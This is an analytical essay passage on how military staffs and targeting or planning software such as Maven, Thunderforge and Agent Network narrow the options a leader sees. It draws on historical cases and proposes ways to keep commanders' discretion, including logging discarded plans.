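General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, sent Barack Obama a request that fits Kissinger's description almost exactly. ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* gives the choices as sending no more troops (which the document called high risk), 40,000 more, or far more than 40,000. McChrystal recommended the middle option.

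General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a different plan, with 10,000 special forces troops to hunt the Taliban and 10,000 trainers for the Afghan army. Woodward reports in *Obama's Wars* that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman, barred this option from leaving the Pentagon. Cartwright replied that he had taken an oath to give advice when asked. He had already taken the plan to an aide to Vice President Joe Biden, who passed a memo about it to Obama. Obama ordered Mullen and Defense Secretary Robert Gates to present it.

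They did so without enthusiasm. Mullen led a four-hour war game on the two troop levels, in which he and General David Petraeus argued that 20,000 troops would not work. Cartwright thought the game had shown that his option was still viable. The director of national intelligence, who had suggested the exercise, called it a good warm-up and asked when the next one was. But he realised that Mullen and Petraeus had no intention of going further.

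On 11 November, two months into the review, Obama told his military advisers, "You have given me one option." Mullen protested that they had tried to offer a range. *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (Woodward, 2010) recounts that everyone had acknowledged that two of the options were not close to feasible, and the other two were variations on 40,000 troops. The four options amounted to about one by the measure of effective variety used earlier for software.

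Obama then wrote his own option. He dictated a six-page "terms sheet" and on 1 December announced 30,000 more troops, with withdrawals to begin in July 2011. The number was halfway between Cartwright's plan and McChrystal's, and three quarters of what the military had asked for. Obama got a limit and an exit date that nobody had offered him, but he still sent a large force to carry out much of McChrystal's strategy.

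Writing the terms himself had drawbacks for Obama. A critic in Small Wars Journal called the sheet a stew of compromises instead of a strategy, and pointed out that Obama could not blame his staff if it failed. Also, when a leader drafts an option at the end of a review, no staff has tested it.

### The extreme option on the Iran list

On 27 December 2019, a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed an American contractor. A week later, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's operations abroad. According to a New York Times report carried by Firstpost, officials had given Donald Trump a list of options that included strikes on Iranian ships, on missile facilities and on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. The Pentagon "tacked on" killing Soleimani, mainly to make the other options seem reasonable. Trump first chose to strike the militias. After watching protesters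 attack the American embassy in Baghdad, he chose to kill Soleimani, which stunned the officials.

If that was the plan, killing Soleimani was a poor choice of filler. Unlike a laboratory decoy, it had an advantage over the alternatives. It was riskier, but it would also hurt Iran more, and an angry president might want that. Anyone who pads a list of options with an extreme one is betting that they know what the leader wants and that it will not change before the decision.

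General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, gives a different account in Middle East Transparent's *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran’s ruthless general*. He had asked for a workable plan against Soleimani soon after taking over in March 2019. In December he recommended striking the militia's supply sites. He also sent a paper on the risks of killing Soleimani, but did not advise against it. He forwarded options to attack an Iranian commander in Yemen, an Iranian ship and sites in southern Iran, but did not recommend them. Trump found the militia strikes inadequate and ordered attacks on Soleimani, the commander in Yemen and the ship. McKenzie dates that order to 29 December, before the embassy protests. MSNBC also reported that the defense secretary, Mark Esper, had made clear he favoured killing Soleimani.

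The claim that the option was filler therefore rests on unnamed officials and may be wrong. McKenzie had reason to present the planning as deliberate, but he also recalls freezing when he heard the order and asking the chairman to repeat it. Whatever the reason for listing the option, the menu let Trump make a choice that the people who prepared it had not expected. All three attacks he ordered went beyond McKenzie's preferred plan, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the agenda-setting thesis.

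Friend, Karlin and DeJonge Schulman (2020), in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, argue that bad military options should not reach any president's desk. James Mattis, an earlier defense secretary, seems to have worked that way. Former officials quoted in The Week's *Trump's previous national security team reportedly talked him out of killing Soleimani* said he probably would not have presented the option. But Mullen treated Cartwright's plan the same way. Somebody has to decide which options are bad, and McKenzie, who had feared the consequences of killing Soleimani, came to think Trump had decided correctly.

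### Cuba, October 1962

John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day his advisers mostly discussed how large an air strike to launch, and Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles. In the evening the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, raised the idea of a naval blockade, a course between attack and diplomacy.

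Over the next few days the idea gained support. The advisers split into two teams, one to write up the air strike and the other the blockade, and each team criticised the other's paper. The Joint Chiefs still pressed for bombing when they met Kennedy on 19 October. Two days later, the general who would have commanded the strike told him that even a large one was not certain to destroy every missile. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. It left him the option of an air strike later and gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down.

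At the end of the crisis, Kennedy again chose an option that was not on the list. He promised Khrushchev that he would withdraw American missiles from Turkey and kept the promise secret from most of his advisers.

In the first change, an adviser proposed the blockade and other advisers developed it, so Kennedy did not quite escape his staff's options. The change is better evidence that a staff can widen the options it offers when some of its members are assigned to build a second plan. Kennedy helped by not holding the group to what he had said on the first day. If he had approved the air strike that evening, this would probably look like another case of a leader with one real option.

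### How they got out

Kennedy had six days before he had to announce anything, and his advisers spent them building a second plan. Johnson's working group had about a month and spent it merging three plans into one, so time alone doesn't explain the difference.

A president can reject the options he is given and still have no others for years, because some take that long to develop. Nixon and Kissinger heard their first briefing on the plan for nuclear war in January 1969, days after taking office. They found its attack options unbelievable and unusable, according to the National Security Archive, and Kissinger began pressing officials for smaller ones. Nixon did not sign a policy calling for them until January 1974.

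Rival advisers helped most when they had a finished alternative and a way to get it to the president. Cartwright had worked out his numbers and could reach Obama through Biden, while Ball wrote the case for withdrawal between other jobs. Criticism without an alternative has less effect. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times account of Trump's decision to attack Iran in February 2026, describes a plan that the Israeli prime minister presented at the White House. American analysts broke it into four parts overnight and judged that killing Iran's supreme leader and crippling its forces were achievable, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were not. Trump went ahead with the first two and treated the other two as someone else's responsibility.

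Splitting the plan let Trump amend it, which a single recommendation would not have allowed. But by the final meeting, none of the doubters was arguing for a different course. Vice President JD Vance called the war a bad idea but promised to support it. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, held that his role was to set out options and risks, not to tell the president what to do. A staff that behaves this way gives up much of its agenda-setting power, but it also leaves the leader's first inclination unopposed.

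Every president has the authority to reject the options his staff gives him, though doing so can hurt him politically. During the Afghanistan review, CIA director Leon Panetta told colleagues that no Democratic president could go against military advice, especially if he had asked for it. Refusing does much less political harm when nothing terrible follows. In June 2019, Iran shot down an unmanned American drone. *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was ‘Not Proportionate’* (Shear, Cooper and Schmitt, 2019) reports that Trump said he had called off an attack with ten minutes to spare, after a general told him that about 150 people would probably die. Trump added that he was in no hurry.

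The leader's own knowledge also matters, but less of it is their own than it seems. Kennedy trusted his planners less after approving the disastrous Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. A leader with that kind of experience may recognize that a list of options is too narrow, but still needs someone else to supply the missing plan. Obama could see for himself that two of his options were versions of the same number, but he knew about the 20,000-troop alternative because Cartwright and Biden had told him.

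### How far to trust these stories

The Vietnam case has the best evidence, since officials wrote most of the documents at the time without expecting the public to read them. Even so, the documents conflict on which option the working group preferred. In a chronology in the Pentagon Papers, the group favours Option B, while in the minutes of 19 November the planners lean towards C. *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (Ford, 1964), a critique by the CIA's member of the group dated 21 November, also treats C as the recommendation.

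Later cases depend more on what participants chose to tell reporters. Woodward's account of 2009 makes Cartwright look principled and Mullen look petty, and a reader cannot tell how much of this came from people who already disliked Mullen. Memoirs have the same weakness. Robert Kennedy's book on the missile crisis presents him as an early opponent of attacking Cuba, but on his brother's secret recordings from the first day, he wonders about a pretext for an invasion.

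The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Historians study the Vietnam options because the war went badly, and reporters wrote about the Soleimani list because the choice shocked people. Few people write about a president choosing from three sensible plans offered by staff. The cases show that staffs can narrow a president's choice and that presidents can sometimes widen it again, but not how often either happens.

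### A staff compared with a program

Everyone in the room knew that Mullen wanted a particular outcome. This made his options suspect but their slant easy to guess, which is why Kissinger could joke about Option Two. A planning program has no reputation or career from which a commander could guess its slant. But an analyst can test it in ways no admiral would tolerate, by running it 1,000 times with the casualty weight changed and seeing which plans appear and disappear. There is also no reason to expect filler options from a program unless its developers have tuned it to get a favoured plan approved.

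A leader can question a person about missing options, and sometimes the person gives way. When Obama challenged him, Mullen eventually said, "Well, yes, sir." But people can also conceal options, as Mullen tried to do. A program that logged every plan it discarded would have kept a searchable record of Cartwright's plan. Somebody would still need a reason to search, though, and a log of 10,000 rejected plans would not show which one a knowledgeable officer would have fought for.

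Rivalry is the clearest advantage human staffs have over a program. Cartwright went around his superior because he believed in the plan, and the law supported him, since members of the Joint Chiefs may give the president independent advice, which the chairman has to submit along with his own. A program has no dissenting member who will bring a discarded option to the commander. A headquarters could make up for this by assigning an officer to build a competing plan and guaranteeing that the commander sees it.

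Accountability for a set of options is weaker than people tend to assume, whether officials or software produce it. Historians can name the two men who drafted the Vietnam options, and Congress could have called them to explain what they left out. With software, the choice of what to leave out may be spread among a developer who set the weights, a contractor who prepared the data and an officer who typed in the task. But officials seldom face consequences for presenting a narrow set of options either. Obama dismissed McChrystal in 2010 over remarks that the general and his aides had made to a magazine, not over the options he had presented.

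## Fielded systems and the claim that commanders decide

Historians can read the drafts of the Vietnam options and see what the working group dropped. Outsiders studying the software that American headquarters now use have mainly press releases, congressional testimony and demonstrations. These describe fairly well how the software finds targets and produces options, but explain very little about how it discards them.

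### Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software analyse drone video. It led to Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds around a single shared map. Every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in one region or of one type) uses the system. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting. The Marine Corps expanded its own licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

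The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Maven's computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares these by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result.

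Maven therefore generates and ranks options, and a person chooses among them. How it prunes options is poorly documented. A detection model normally displays only objects it rates above some level of confidence. Analysts check the labels on the screen, which catches false alarms but not objects that were never displayed. The public demonstrations also do not show which aircraft the algorithm drops before it ranks the rest. If it ranks by time, distance and fuel, the nearest aircraft may come first even though one farther away carries a smaller bomb that would spare a neighboring house.

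These menus are narrower than the ones an army staff writes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, said in March 2026 that Maven's users now go from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action", but he seems to have meant a way of striking that one target. Refusing such an option often just means not striking yet. In the setter model, a chooser with a tolerable fallback like that is better protected, so a commander considering a single strike may be in a fairly strong position.

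Headquarters may also use Maven for some broader planning. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. A program used this way would do part of what Simon called intelligence as well as design. There is no public information on how often headquarters use it this way.

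Maven's biggest known test is Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. He said that targeting timelines had fallen from days to seconds, and the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Presumably the two figures cover different parts of the process, but he did not define either.

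A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but individual decisions could have taken longer, because several officers can approve strikes at once and planners may have prepared many of the strikes before the war. To judge how much discretion those officers had, an outsider would need to know how long each officer spent on a target and which alternatives they saw.

According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces hit an Iranian girls' school early in the war because reportedly outdated data labelled it a military facility. An officer who sees only such a label could approve a strike without knowing that the data behind it is out of date. NOTUS does not attribute the label to the software, and a human staff with the same data could have made the same error.

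Maven also reduces the number of people who might object. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using it matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2009, Obama learned of a missing option because an officer who believed in it went around his superior, and a cell of 20 has fewer people who might do that.

### Thunderforge and Agent Network

Thunderforge is closer to the planning software in the bridge example. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Defense One (2025) reported that it would help the Indo-Pacific and European commands with work such as developing campaigns and allocating resources across a region.

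The system's planned functions cover more of a staff's work than Maven's strike menus do. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it would draft operations plans and orders, automatically war-game courses of action, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Software agents would also "refine proposed courses of action", according to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk. The quoted phrase does not specify who proposes them. A planner who writes three plans and has the software improve them sets much more of the agenda than one who asks the software to write all three.

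An official at the Indo-Pacific Command told Defense One (2025) that the command was about to use Thunderforge to assess courses of action in the second half of the Pacific Sentry exercise. It is hard to tell from public sources how far the system has moved beyond exercises.

The best-known figure about its performance, a 36% reduction in planning time, comes from Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising the company's own eBook. It is therefore the vendor's claim, not a finding of the Defense Innovation Unit. The page does not identify the planning that was timed or the baseline. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure whether commanders saw a better range of plans.

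The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, a newer system, in June 2026. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The contractors include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. The department did not say how many options a commander sees, how the agents rank them, or what happens to those the commander does not see.

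The public record on the four operations looks like this:

| System | Generating | Pruning | Ordering | Choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Finds possible targets and proposes assets to strike them | Filters sensor data; rules for dropping strike options undocumented | Ranks assets | User selects an asset and orders the strike |
| Thunderforge | Drafts plans; unclear who proposes the first ideas | Undocumented | Compares advantages and risks; ranking undocumented | Undocumented, presumably the commander |
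| Agent Network | Turns intelligence into options | Undocumented | Presents options; ranking undocumented | Commander |

Secrecy explains part of this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco have studied Maven closely, but in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) they acknowledge that classification and the rapid spread of new systems limit what they know about current use. The Pentagon may have good records of what these systems discard. The undocumented cells are gaps in public knowledge and do not show that the software prunes options badly.

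### What officials promise

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, made the best-known official statement on 11 March 2026, during the war, when he said that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. This clearly promises human approval, but it does not cover how a target or an attack plan becomes an option. Cooper also said, in a part of the statement quoted in Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, that AI tools sift vast amounts of data so that leaders can "cut through the noise". Deciding what counts as noise is pruning. If the software treats a report of children near a building as noise, an officer can make the final decision, as Cooper promised, without ever knowing about the report.

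The Agent Network release goes further, promising that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The department seems to count only the choices that reach a commander as decisions. If "every decision" included choosing which options to show and which to drop, the commander would have to look at everything the agents scanned, and the system would save no time.

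The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems* (January 2023 version), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive leaves "appropriate" open, so it can cover both a missile defence system with seconds to react and a slow drone. A defence official cited the directive when telling NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive's wording is looser, because designers can allow for judgment without anyone having to exercise it over each strike.

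The directive's scope matters more for planning software. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that only proposes plans does not fire anything, so it is probably excluded, even if its plans determine which weapons fire and where. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring more of the work that precedes an attack under the policy, but a duty to preserve "judgment over the use of force" could still require only approval at the end.

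In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions over replacing them. Any revision matters to the person choosing from a menu of options only if it covers the software that writes and discards those options.

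The Senate Armed Services Committee has come closest to addressing planning. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it approved a defence bill on 10 June with new rules for military AI. The bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would therefore cover the writing of options, which the promises about final decisions do not. But NOTUS points out that the bill does not describe what that judgment would involve. The military might be able to comply by having a commander glance at three finished plans.

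Retired Air Force general David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that "the critical distinction" is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to an attack and AI that controls it. Planning software can be hard to classify this way. A program that offers three plans and follows the commander's choice plainly supports the decision, but it may also have ruled out the plan the commander would have wanted.

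### Writing the commander's intent in advance

Witnesses at a hearing in September 2026 warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University had made a similar argument in May, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They think that asking a person to approve or veto a strike comes far too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that leave the person few choices. Requiring approval at every earlier step would solve this, but would give up the speed that makes the software attractive.

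One proposal is to build the commander's intent into the software before the operation, as constraints and weights that guide every automated step. It uses an idea from signal processing to distinguish parts of the system's behaviour that should change slowly, such as its objectives and legal limits, from parts that should change fast, such as its reaction to a new radar. A weighting function sets how strongly the system expresses each kind of behaviour, so a commander could hold the objectives steady and damp the quick reactions.

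The mathematics is more of an analogy than a design so far. It is unclear what it would mean for a decision to fire to be expressed at half strength. Annett and Giordano also use S for the system's resulting behaviour in their text and for supervisory constraints in their diagram's caption. They report no trial and are still working on a fuzzy-logic version, in which control can be partly human and partly automatic.

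The underlying idea is sound enough to test on the bridge. Suppose the commander's intent is to be quick but keep casualties down, and somebody has to turn that into a weight for the decision matrix. With the relative-value scores used earlier, and the rest of the weight going to time, the winner is:

| Weight on casualties | Road attack | Night fording | Helicopter assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | **60** | 40 | 58 |
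| 50% | 50 | 50 | **55** |
| 60% | 40 | **60** | 52 |

All three weights are reasonable readings of the same sentence. The helicopter assault wins only if the weight on casualties is between about 43% and 54%. The person who sets that weight therefore determines which plan wins, probably without knowing it and possibly before anyone knows about the bridge.

A commander who sets the weight and has seen a table like this one has exercised their discretion early and kept most of it. If a contractor sets a default of 50% and nobody changes it, the contractor has more influence over the result than the commander. The staff could also end up in control when it drafts the commander's intent, because an engineer would then be encoding a planner's words that the commander had only signed.

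Annett and Giordano accept that authority would shift to "the design and calibration of decision environments", and they want responsibility to extend to the people who do that work. This is consistent, but the central issue then becomes who those people are, and they leave that largely to future doctrine.

Timing is another difficulty, because weights written a week earlier can't reflect what a commander may learn only on the night, for example, that one company has never forded a river in the dark. Early encoding can also lock in a mistake, such as the planners' reading of "seize" as "fight for".

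Commanders can set limits in advance more easily than weights. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) argues that commanders should be "architects of restraint" who set confidence thresholds and automatic circuit-breakers before the fighting starts. A rule such as "no plan with more than 35 expected casualties" needs less interpretation than a weight of 55%, though the commander still has to trust the casualty estimate. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's result suggests that a well-chosen threshold can protect the person choosing even when the searcher is hostile.

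Annett and Giordano are right that approval comes late, but their argument supports adding an earlier stage of control much more strongly than giving up the later one. The Army's planning process already has both stages.

### Other remedies and what they take

The other remedies all use some of the commander's time, so they compete with each other. Suppose a commander has 15 minutes to approve a plan and needs two minutes to read one. Reading a menu of three takes six minutes and leaves nine. The times below are guesses meant to show the trade-offs:

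| Remedy | Operation it mainly affects | Commander's extra time | Work for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the commander edit plans | Choosing | 4 minutes | Someone has to recheck the plan |
| Show discarded plans with reasons | Pruning | 3 minutes | Designers have to group the plans and record the reasons |
| Require distinct plans | Pruning and ordering | Almost none | Designers have to define "distinct" |
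| Add a rival generator | Generating | 6 minutes | A second system to buy, connect and test |
| Have the staff draft a plan first | Generating | 2 minutes | About 20 minutes for several officers |

Letting commanders edit the plans restores something like the open rule of the setter model, which allows amendments to a proposal. An edit is quick to type, but it can change other parts of the plan. If moving a company alters 12 other assignments and each takes 20 seconds to check, the commander needs four minutes to check them all. A program that highlighted the changes would help. Editing is less useful for finding an idea that none of the three plans contains.

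Showing a commander every discarded plan is impractical when there are hundreds, as in the Air Force's DASH trials. The software could sort them into, say, six kinds and show the best of each with the reason it was rejected, for the commander to review at 30 seconds each. The reasons may be more useful than the plans, because they show the commander which constraints to question. If waiting two days for bridging equipment was rejected because it misses the deadline, a call to brigade about the deadline might make a much safer operation possible. The software has to give the rule that actually removed the plan, because a language model that explains a rejection afterwards may produce a plausible reason that had no part in it.

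Requiring distinct plans adds little work for the commander, though very different plans can take a little longer to compare. It also lowers the plans' average score, and somebody has to decide which differences count, as Schubert and colleagues did for their platoons.

A rival generator is the most demanding of the five. Even having two language models available can be hard, as Maven's recent history shows. Anthropic's Claude was the only model behind Maven's language tools when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over limits on its use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified systems takes a lot of work. CSIS notes that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

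Having several models available in Maven does not provide rival planners, because a second model would use the same data and platform, and the same algorithm might rank its options. Eavey's committees gained too little from that kind of duplicate. A real rival would need its own estimate of the enemy and its own scoring. Since six more minutes of reading is a lot during a battle, a headquarters might do better to run the rival on past missions, identify the kinds of plan the main system keeps missing, and fix those gaps in advance.

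If the staff drafts a plan before consulting the software, the commander has one plan that the software did not influence. The pilots who sketched their own routes noticed risks that others missed, although the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did no worse. An Army prototype described in C4ISRNET's *Army AI helper would suggest actions in multidomain fights* offered a practical version of this approach. The commander entered a plan and the system graphed it against machine-made alternatives, though the fairness of that comparison depends on the simulation behind it.

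Even in the DASH trials, people needed more than 15 minutes to write their plans, so a staff that started one when a 15-minute clock began would not finish in time. Campaign planning of the kind Thunderforge is meant to support takes days, so there is little excuse for skipping this 20-minute step.

Requiring distinct plans and showing the kinds of plan that failed give the most benefit for the time they take, since together they need about three minutes and address the stage about which the least information is public. Neither helps with an idea that the software never generated, so a headquarters with more time should also have its staff write a plan. Software that produces options "within seconds" saves enough time for all of these steps, unless the enemy or a superior forces the commander to choose just as quickly.

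### Missing data

The Pentagon has published counts of users and targets. To measure a commander's discretion, an outsider would need quite different numbers:

- Rejections: how often commanders refuse every option.
- Edits: how often they change a plan before approving it, and how much.
- Reruns: how often they ask for another menu, and whether the new one differs.
- Rank and time: how often they choose the top-ranked option, and how long they look at it.
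- Pruned options: what the software removed, and under which rule.

Most of these measures are ambiguous on their own. If commanders approved the top option 98% of the time, the software might be excellent or the commanders might have stopped reading. If they typically spent ten seconds on it, the second explanation would be more likely. Few reruns could mean that the first menu was good, or that everyone had learned that a rerun produces the same kind of menu.

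Logs of pruned options would be the most useful because they allow a direct check. Reviewers could draw 300 discarded plans at random from many missions and ask experienced commanders, without time pressure, whether they would have preferred any of them to the plan chosen. At a minute each, this would take five hours. If the commanders preferred none, the true rate of better plans among those discarded would probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time. Even then, a program that discards 300 plans for every problem could be dropping up to three better ones each time. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 plans and 50 hours of review, which is still modest for a system with more than 50,000 users.

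Experts cited by The Runway, an Australian air force site, warn that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, testing facilities and procedures to verify fast-changing AI systems independently. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network called tracking every software agent's performance a major challenge and expected governing all of them to be nearly impossible. If each agent can discard information before passing the rest along, a log of the final options would miss most of what was discarded.

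Some of these records should stay secret, since a list of rejected attack plans would help an enemy. Rejection rates, editing rates and viewing times for a whole year would reveal much less. The Senate's bill would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing, but a commander never seeing a good plan is unlikely to count as an incident.
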